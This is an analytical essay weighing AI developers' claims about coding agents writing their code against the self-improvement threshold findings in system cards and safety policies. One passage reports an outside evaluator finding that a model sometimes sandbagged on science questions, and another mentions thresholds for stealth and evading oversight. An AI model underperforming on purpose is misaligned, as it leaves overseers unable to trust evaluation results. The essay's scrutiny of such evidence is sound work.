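# AI developers' claims about their coding agents and the low autonomy findings in their system cards

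## The two accounts and what each one measures

AI developers publish two accounts of what their coding agents, which are AI models that write and run programs over many steps, can do. In announcements and interviews, developers say the agents do a large part of their companies' own work, but in safety documents they report that the same models fall short of automating AI research. OpenAI gave both accounts of one model on February 5, 2026. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) placed it below the company's threshold for concern, stating that it "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement".

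The two accounts can both be true. OpenAI's staff had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. A model can help a good deal with that work and still fall short of "High", which roughly means being worth an extra engineer for every researcher in the company. If the help reached that level, the safety finding is wrong. OpenAI called the effect a "powerful acceleration" of its teams but gave no figure.

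### The vocabulary of the safety documents

A developer publishes a system card with a model to report its tests and safety judgments. A risk report is a periodic written argument about the level of risk from a developer's models, sometimes with a fuller private version. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company, which makes the Claude models, to a risk report every three to six months, regardless of launches. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and shares the full text with at least 200 employees.

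Both kinds of document report where a model stands against capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in a developer's safety policy, that trigger stronger safeguards or further duties. When a developer puts a model below a threshold, it usually makes an inability claim, which is that the model scored low when testers asked it to do the dangerous thing and therefore cannot do it. Such claims get weaker as models improve. OpenAI reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deception and sabotage, warned that the model's gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability".

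A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test, through tools, instructions, time and computing power. Part of this work is building the harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent by running code, using tools and keeping notes. In one example of strong elicitation, the security firm Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns on each hacking challenge and made it resume when it gave up or asked for a hint. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an example of weak elicitation. The company acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basics such as chain-of-thought prompting (telling the model to reason step by step) and best-of-N (sampling several answers and keeping the best), though it thought this was unlikely to have hidden much ability.

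### What use at work implies about the tests

Suppose a test finds that a model cannot trace the cause of a failed training run, but the company's researchers use the same model to trace such causes every week. Either the test was too weak, because the model had a poorer harness, less computing power or fewer attempts than the researchers give it, or it measured something else, such as how well the model works without the researchers steering it. A test result can also be too low because of sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on science questions, even when its instructions gave it no goal that would explain it.

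The inference is stronger for AI research than for most of the dangers developers test for. A company that tests whether its model could help build a bioweapon has to guess how hard a determined attacker would work, and the attacker may work harder than the testers did. For AI research, the most determined user is the company itself. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) says the company does not expect anyone else to put significantly more effort into machine learning research than it does, so it may count its own progress at speeding up that research as evidence, alongside test scores.

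Still, a success is evidence only about the part of the work the agent did. "The agent debugged its own training" could describe an engineer who noticed a problem, pointed the agent at the right logs, threw out two wrong diagnoses and kept the third. Most of the examples in OpenAI's announcement could have involved people in this way. In one, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per turn. The model devised simple text-matching rules, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. A test that found it incapable of such an analysis would be wrong, but the researcher supplied the question, and we don't know whether the model would have thought to ask it. Announcements also collect successes without counting failed attempts, while a test records the total number of attempts.

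Tests can also overstate how much AI helps. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) doubt that rising benchmark scores translate directly into productivity, because benchmarks leave out the difficulties of fitting a tool into real work. They add that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue. They propose fourteen metrics, from staff surveys to the share of research spending that goes to capital, because they argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly.

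### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the apparent conflict between the two accounts comes from numbers that sound alike. At a hypothetical company, the typical engineer merged 100 lines of code a day before AI agents arrived and now merges 500, of which AI wrote 450.

| Quantity | Definition | At the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Merged-code share | The fraction of code accepted into a company's codebase that AI wrote | 90% |
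| Code output multiple | Code merged per engineer per day, divided by the level before AI agents | 5 |
| Researcher uplift | How many times faster staff would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it | Perhaps 1.5 |
| Overall acceleration | How many times faster a developer's models improve than they did before AI contributed much to the research | Perhaps 1.2 |
| Autonomy | Work done without human direction | Unknown |

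The company can get the first two from its own records, but they don't determine the third, uplift. Much of the extra code may be worth little, and typing may never have been what slowed the engineer down. Estimating uplift requires a judgment about what the staff would have done without AI, which nobody can observe directly. Overall acceleration is judged by the finished models, so it depends on computing power and luck with ideas as well as on staff.

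Autonomy can vary independently of all four. Staff could get a large uplift from agents that need a new instruction every ten minutes, and an agent could run unattended all night and produce nothing useful. The usual measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, typically 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would take. A 50% time horizon of four hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, not that it works for four hours.

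The meaning of "autonomy" has also changed in the safety documents. OpenAI used to test for a single category, Model Autonomy, which *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) split into three: AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without a human directing them), and the ability to survive and replicate outside the company's control. One reason was that self-improvement needs different tests from the other two. So a low finding on self-improvement is about research ability, and a model that gets one could in principle still be quite able to act alone.

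### Four meanings of "uplift"

Even researcher uplift has several readings. Anthropic reported a productivity uplift of about four times from a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, complained that outsiders could not tell what had gone up fourfold. He separated four notions:

- Serial uplift is how much faster everyone would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do equally well without AI. At 4x, each person gets four hours of work done in every hour.
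- Parallel uplift is how many times larger the company would have to be, with similar people and no AI. At 4x, a lab of 500 becomes a lab of 2,000.
- Speed-up on current tasks is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. A week of charts that would have taken a month by hand counts as about 4x, even if nobody would have bothered to make most of them.
- Share of work done is the fraction that AI carries out. AI writes nine lines in ten, and a person decides what the program is for.

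"Researcher uplift" as defined above is serial uplift, the most demanding measure. Adding people helps less than speeding people up, because new colleagues have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Share of work done is the hardest measure to convert into any other. Greenblatt guessed that serial uplift at Anthropic with Mythos Preview was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and said he had low confidence in this. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees' estimates were also closer to 1.5 than to 4.

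Uplift then has to pass through two more steps before it shows up as overall acceleration. Research needs experiments as well as people, and experiments need computing power. Redwood Research's rough formula, for increases of less than about thirtyfold, is

$$\text{speed of research} = \text{uplift}^{0.55} \times \text{experiment compute}^{0.45}$$

with both inputs measured against their old level. A fourfold uplift with the same computing power makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Research in turn drives only about two thirds of AI progress in this model, and the rest comes from larger training runs, which go on at their old pace. That leaves overall progress at about 1.75 times its former speed. (The 1.2 in the table is the same calculation from an uplift of 1.5.) The exponent matters a lot. Greenblatt finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, and with those a fourfold uplift gives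 an overall acceleration of about 1.3 or 2.1.

Doubling overall progress requires an uplift of about 5.3 under Greenblatt's preferred numbers. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from similar assumptions and gets 4 to 9. She also includes an effect that Greenblatt set aside. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She suggests it would need to be around 10 after several months, though she calls the figure very uncertain. On either estimate, a company whose staff are twice as productive is well short of doubling the pace of progress.

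### The three developers' thresholds

OpenAI has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches Critical when it is a superhuman research-scientist agent, or when it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

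OpenAI's High threshold is defined by a model's impact on the company's staff, so the company's own experience is the most direct evidence of whether a model meets it. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex shortens the definition to "equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer" and rules out High based on two tests. A test can measure the model's skill, which the shortened wording seems to describe, but the full definition concerns how much researchers gain from the model.

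*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 essay, objects more sharply to OpenAI's Critical threshold. It argues that a fivefold speed-up is too permissive compared with Anthropic's twofold, that OpenAI certifies itself, and that nobody has defined a "generational" improvement or said how many months "several" is. It proposes a halt once the 50% time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator, passes two months. The essay seems right about measurement. Its comparison with Anthropic is less straightforward, because Anthropic attaches milder consequences to its lower number: outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, and a promise to delay development only in certain competitive situations.

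Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Those for machine learning research mark the point where a model's abilities could, without proper management, "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". The company introduced its framework in May 2024 and added a tier of lower warning levels in the April 2026 version. For machine learning research, the new tier covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances, so it adds no earlier warning level for research speed. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, considers it an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

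Anthropic's threshold has moved the most. In October 2024 it was a single threshold, which a model could reach either by automating the work of an entry-level researcher or by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. In March 2025 the company split it into two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the lower level at a model that could do the whole job of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. The upper level was two years of average progress in one year, whether Anthropic "observed or projected" it. Anthropic put the average for 2018 to 2024 at 35-fold growth a year in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with more efficient methods, so the upper level meant roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year. The policy also let Anthropic rule out both levels if a model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take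 an expert two to eight hours.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, that of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold and kept only the test of pace, which was whether a model could "compress" two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for its stronger models whether or not they crossed the lower threshold, and in the new policy's introduction it attributes the main changes to competition among developers, so the difficulty of ruling the threshold out may not be why the company dropped it.

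Readers then asked whether the new sentence meant doubling the progress of AI or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic answered that it meant the progress of AI. The version in force since July gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would see without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest sustained rate from before those contributions. It also requires that the automation of research be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, and that the trend look likely to speed up further. If progress used to be ninefold a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold a year, or two years of growth in one.

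The July revision also settled how to treat a case where AI tools greatly speed up progress but other factors slow it by as much. The overall pace would look flat, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. So under the present wording, a company's agents could write nearly all its code and do a large share of its research, and its safety documents could still truthfully put its models below the threshold. The old wording left much less room for that, because a model that does an entry-level researcher's whole job has crossed the old threshold regardless of the pace of progress.

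But the word "expect" lets a forecast trigger the threshold before anyone has measured a doubling. In early November 2026, Cotra reports, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed from current models.

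## Public statements and company records of AI-written code

### The 90% prediction

The most widely quoted claim about AI-written code began as a forecast. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all code. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program was for and make the overall design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

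In September, when the six months were up, Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction had failed, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that this was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

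The correction got less attention than the 90% figure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* changed "many teams" to "most teams" and added Amodei's remark that teams had become roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic does not seem to have had a settled figure at the time. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, the company's coding agent, told NPR that Claude Code wrote most of Anthropic's code but declined to give a percentage. "We're still working on the science", he said in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), which carried NPR's report that October.

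Ryan Greenblatt checked the October statement against Amodei's interviews and private conversations with Anthropic employees. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* he concluded that AI wrote around 90% of merged code on a minority of teams and "more like 50%" across the company. The figure was probably closer to 90% if he included all code that was at all useful, even single-use scripts.

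The choice of what to count could move the figure that far. If an engineer merges 100 lines of code, half of them written by AI, and also has AI write 400 lines of throwaway scripts to check on experiments, AI wrote 50% of the merged code and 90% of all the code. Greenblatt preferred the merged count because he thought most people have something like it in mind when they hear such a claim. He included merged code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for browsing experiment results, and excluded code that models produce during their own training.

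Greenblatt had no company data, so his 50% figure is an informed guess. He also guessed that even if AI did write 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, since AI makes low-value code so easy to produce that people write a lot of it.

### Claims of 100%, and Google's series

By January 2026 some engineers were saying that AI wrote all of their code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that Cherny had not made even small edits by hand for more than two months. He had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He said the share of AI-written code across the rest of Anthropic was "pretty much 100%". An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name "roon" also said he no longer wrote any code.

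An Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a lower company-wide figure, between 70% and 90%. Cherny's claim about his own work may be accurate, but it probably isn't typical, because he leads the team that builds the tool and few engineers are likely to use it more. The remark from OpenAI covers one person, so it can't be used as a company-wide figure.

According to TechSpot, Google put its company-wide share of AI-written code at 25% in October 2024, 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. Chan and colleagues, citing Google's parent company Alphabet, describe the 50% as a share of new code. If Google used the same definition each time, the figures are decent evidence of a trend. They are weak evidence about how Google DeepMind builds its models, because most of Google does not do AI research.

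Percentages from different companies are hard to compare because they measure different things. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the AI-written share of code in the company's repositories at 20% to 30%. Those repositories hold years of old work, so the figure would be well below the AI-written share of new code. The financial company Chime said that the AI-assisted share of the code it shipped rose from 29% to 84% in four months, but "AI-assisted" could include a function that a person wrote and an AI tidied up. Nolan also cites a study in the journal *Science*, which found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States, far below the shares that AI developers report for themselves.

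### Amodei's estimate of the total speed-up

Amodei gave a much smaller number in early 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about productivity instead of lines of code. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, already "write" all the lines of software in some sense. Nobody measures their usefulness that way. Amodei agreed and said his 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic, but called it "a very weak criterion".

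He then set out a spectrum of stronger ones. The first is AI writing 100% of lines rather than 90%, which he considers a big step in productivity. The next two are AI doing 90% and then 100% of the whole job as it exists today, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos. The last is a 90% fall in the demand for software engineers. He said that even if AI did 100% of today's tasks, engineers would find higher-level things to do.

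Patel pressed Amodei on why, if coding models help so much, the company with the best one doesn't pull ahead of the others. Amodei answered that the advantage was real but recent. He said coding models were giving "maybe, I don't know, a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with maybe 5% six months earlier, when the effect was too small to notice. He did not define "total factor speed up", but since he was explaining why the leading companies had stayed level, he probably meant something close to overall acceleration, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2.

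In the same winter, Anthropic's spokesperson put the share of code written by AI at 70% to 90%, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total effect at 15% to 20%. These figures measure different things, so both can be right. A few months earlier, Amodei had talked of teams that were ten times as productive, which is harder to reconcile with his later estimate. Either he meant the quantity of code, or those teams' work was not what limited the company's progress. His 15% to 20% is also an off-the-cuff guess, with no method that outsiders can check. But it is an estimate of the total effect, which is what matters for the safety thresholds and which the code shares don't measure.

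### Anthropic's measured records

In June 2026 Anthropic published figures from its own systems in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. Greenblatt's figure of 50% for October 2025 is consistent with that rise.

According to a footnote, Anthropic's leaders had been saying 90% or more because they also counted scripts and experimental code, the same ambiguity Greenblatt had run into. The 80% covers only lines merged to production, and Anthropic considers it conservative. The software that attributes lines to Claude misses some, and the lines it doesn't attribute include auto-generated files. People therefore wrote less than a fifth of the merged code by hand, perhaps much less.

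The same publication gives a code output multiple of 8. The typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. It adds that it does not reward anyone for producing more lines. (In a staff poll that March, the median answer for the gain in output was about 4x.)

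The baseline is slightly unclear. The introduction compares today's output with 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares it with 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, uses 2021 to 2024. Output per engineer was flat over those four years, so 2024 alone gives the same baseline as the whole period. Including 2025 would lower the multiple a little, because output had begun to climb by then.

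The denominator matters more. Anthropic's chart divides the code by "active contributors", meaning everyone who authored code in the previous twelve months. If people in sales start merging occasional fixes because of agents, they join the count and lower the average. If occasional contributors give up coding, the average rises without anyone working faster. Kwa doubts that either effect is large.

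Kwa takes two other problems more seriously. The first is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR experiment, ten open-source developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with AI (95% confidence interval). At a middle value of 1.83, an eightfold rise in lines would be about a 4.4-fold rise in comparable code. Kwa calls that middle value sketchy. He doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because he thinks AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and he says newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones.

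People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Such code may be worth only a small fraction of what an engineer would otherwise have written, but it counts in full towards the multiple.

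Some of the extra work is clearly useful, though. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on them, so the fixes benefited the company without saving it four years of work.

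Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck now that there is more code to check. Claude now checks every proposed change for defects before the change can be merged. A retrospective analysis found that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. For readability, the company relies on staff opinion. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

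### Claude's success rate, as judged by Claude

Anthropic also grades its staff's Claude Code sessions to measure whether Claude did what people asked, which the volume of code doesn't show. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

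Another copy of Claude grades each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. That is a reasonable standard, but a judge that reads only the transcript can miss a bug that turns up a week later. Staff also choose which problems to give the agent, and they may choose differently as they learn what works. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term.

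The share of coding sessions that count as successful depends heavily on the standard used. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) graded about 400,000 sessions, mostly from people outside the company, by two standards. The first was a model's judgment of whether the user got what they set out to get. The second, "verified success", also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the request, or the user saying that it had worked. Of the sessions in which people in software jobs used the agent to produce code, 89% were at least partly successful by the model's judgment and 34% were verified successes.

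The true rate of full success is probably between those two numbers, because many good sessions leave no hard evidence and partial success is easy to reach. The 76% may still be right, since Anthropic's staff are not typical users and the tasks differ. But the gap means that a success rate graded by a model is not directly comparable to a score on a test whose correct answers are known in advance. The rise from 26% to 76% is better evidence than the 76% itself, provided the grading model and its instructions stayed the same.

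### From 8 times to 45 times

Anthropic reported larger numbers in the autumn in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, reports from the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and that code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. He notes that Anthropic does not specify what counts as a contribution.

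If those contributions are merged code, Anthropic passed 90% sometime between May and September 2026, 14 to 18 months after Amodei predicted it would take three to six months. Greenblatt had expected 9 to 15 months.

The 8 and the 45 are both daily amounts per engineer, and both use 2024 as the base year, but they may not count the same code or the same people. The June figure was merged lines divided by the number of people who had authored code in the past year. "Contributed" could be broader than "merged", and "engineer" could be narrower than "active contributor". Comparing the two numbers, along with the earlier quarters from Kwa, gives some reason to suspect a change.

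| Quarter | Code per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | – |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 2.3-fold |
| Q2 2026 | 8 | 1.4-fold |
| Q3 2026 | Over 45 | Over 5.6-fold |

The June figure covered only about the first half of its quarter, and Kwa's extrapolation puts output above 10 by the end of June. The rise from there to 45 is still about fourfold. Better models and larger teams of agents might explain it, or Anthropic might have started to include scripts and experimental code, as its leaders did in their spoken claims. There is no way to tell without a definition of what the figures count, so the two numbers don't establish a fivefold gain in one summer.

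Claude's share of merged code must also be consistent with the reported increase in the total. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times their entire 2024 output. If they merge 45 times as much and Claude writes 90%, the remainder is 4.5 times their 2024 output. Engineers who now mostly direct and review are surely not typing more than four times as much as they did then. If they typed the same amount, Claude's share of the 45-fold total would be about 98%. So either the true share is well above 90%, or most of the remainder is auto-generated files and lines Claude wrote that the software failed to attribute to it.

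The percentage of code written by AI is also becoming a poor measure of change. If an engineer types the same amount every day while total output rises from 10 to 50 times the old level, the AI share rises only from 90% to 98%. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put the 90% in the same headline as Anthropic's warning that a dramatic acceleration was imminent. The figure gives little support to the warning, because the share could be that high whether overall progress had risen by a fifth or tenfold.

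### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of its overall AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026) reported that Claude did this share of the tasks by itself, which is an overstatement because people were supervising the work. According to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026), the 26% refers to tasks on which Claude was graded AL4 on a scale of autonomy. By a looser standard, Claude was involved in more than 90% of the company's research and development.

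This measure is much closer to what the safety thresholds are about than any count of code, but it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Judging who was leading is harder than checking whether a program runs. The share of tasks also depends on how the work is divided. Checking 500 training logs could count as one task or 500, and deciding what to train next counts as one task however important it is.

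Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work the staff used to do, without taking any of their time, and nothing else changed, the same people could do about a third more work. The gain would be smaller if much of the work Claude leads would not otherwise have been done, and larger if Claude also speeds up the tasks that people still lead.

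In the study of 400,000 sessions, users still made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. The users were mainly customers, so the balance inside Anthropic may be different.

*When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that compared Claude models' planning with that of Anthropic's own researchers. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It picked the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and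 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher was known to have gone wrong, so the 64% figure doesn't mean that the model plans better than the staff do. As a check, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A model that is often right when a person is wrong is useful as a second opinion, but to be put in charge it would also have to recognise the good steps that people already take. The improvement between models is still notable, because both were tested on the same 129 moments.

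### Run time and task length

Developers also advertise how long their agents can keep working. In September 2025, Anthropic said Claude Sonnet 4.5 could stay focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In November, OpenAI said GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours. When METR first measured the models' 50% time horizons, it found about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and under three hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

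Run times and time horizons can differ by a factor of ten without contradicting each other, because run time is how long the agent works and a time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the same task. An agent can run for 30 hours on something a person would finish in five, because it waits for slow tests or follows a wrong idea and has to start again. It can also be much faster than a person, as with the crashing training jobs, where two hours of Claude's time replaced two or three days of an engineer's.

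Some long jobs also divide into short ones. An agent that builds an application one feature at a time, and runs the tests after each, may never face a step that would take a person more than an hour. With a time horizon of two hours, it can work for a day or more as long as the tests catch its mistakes. Finding the one wrong assumption in a research project doesn't divide up like that. Advertised runs are also normally ones that went well, whereas the definition of a time horizon includes a failure rate.

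The time a task takes a person is easy to confuse with the time a model spends on it, and Anthropic has done so. *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. METR's figure was for tasks that take a person at least that long, and the model may have needed far less time.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a team of Claude agents had worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000.

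That result is impressive, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The 800 hours are little evidence of how impressive it is, because they are a total across agents working in parallel. That total is about ten times what two people work in a week, and it measures how much effort Anthropic paid for rather than the length of a task.

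Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long people leave Claude Code alone in ordinary use, which none of the figures above measure. It timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Only one turn in a thousand ran longer than about 42 minutes, at a time when METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.

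Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, since METR tests models without interruptions or real consequences. It still concludes that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the 42 minutes measure how long Claude runs, while the five hours measure how long a task would take a person. If Claude works about ten times as fast as a person, as it did on the crashing training jobs, it could finish a seven-hour human task in 42 minutes. One favourable example can't establish the usual ratio, but it shows that a 42-minute turn and a five-hour horizon may represent similar amounts of work.

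Anthropic's other evidence is better. The length of the longest turns nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, whereas one would expect jumps with each new model if ability had been the only limit. People were probably getting used to the tool and trying bigger jobs. Inside the company, people stepped in an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suspects this was partly because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, but it hasn't established the cause.

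The turn lengths also leave out non-interactive use, where a program or a schedule starts the agent and nobody is watching. A 30-hour run would often be non-interactive, so the study doesn't show that 30-hour runs are rare.

In interactive use, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, most often to supply missing technical context or a correction. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

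## Capability tests and threshold judgments in system cards

### How a model gets its score

When developers test a model for a system card, they give it a task, some tools and a limit on time or computing power. The model works without the added context and corrections that experienced users of Claude Code provide. Usually a program or another model grades the result. The developer compares the score with a pass mark it chose and then decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

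OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, covers five tests of AI self-improvement.

| Test | Task | Limits and scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find and resolve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Must give correct results and run faster than a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster | One H100 (a data-centre chip); share of training time saved |
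| PostTrainBench Lite | Train a raw model to do well on a given benchmark | One H100 and five hours; 0 matches the raw model, 1 matches or beats a professionally finished version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning competition problems | Up to three trial submissions; rank among strong solutions |

The debugging test most resembles a researcher's daily work. Each bug had taken up hours or days of experienced OpenAI researchers' time. Six of the tasks ask the model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that the company had found in real experiments, without telling it what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 32 out of 41 (78.05%). OpenAI judged this below its "indicative threshold" for High because the model still solved only some of the difficult problems.

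That comparison is demanding because OpenAI built the test from 41 bugs its researchers had already solved. But the High threshold only requires a model to be as useful to every researcher as a mid-career engineer would be, and few mid-career engineers could fix every bug that anyone at the company has fixed. OpenAI does not report how many of the 41 such an engineer would fix, and its discussion of the result does not give a numerical threshold.

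OpenAI explains more about how it sets pass marks in biology. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting in the same card, 19 scientists with doctorates answered the questions, and OpenAI set the pass mark at 54%, the score of the 80th-percentile scientist. Astra scored 41%, or 45% with its refusals counted as correct.

On the NanoGPT test, the best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI correctly cautioned that the task "does not demonstrate the ability to design, derisk, and operate" training runs at the largest scale. A model that can't speed up a small training run probably can't manage a large one, but a model that can speed up a small one may or may not be able to manage a large one.

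### An Anthropic test that models outgrew

Anthropic used a similar test from 2025 onwards. The model must speed up a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors. Anthropic set the pass mark at a fourfold speed-up, which it estimated would take a skilled person four to eight hours. Claude Opus 4 reached about threefold in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 about 16-fold in November 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026.

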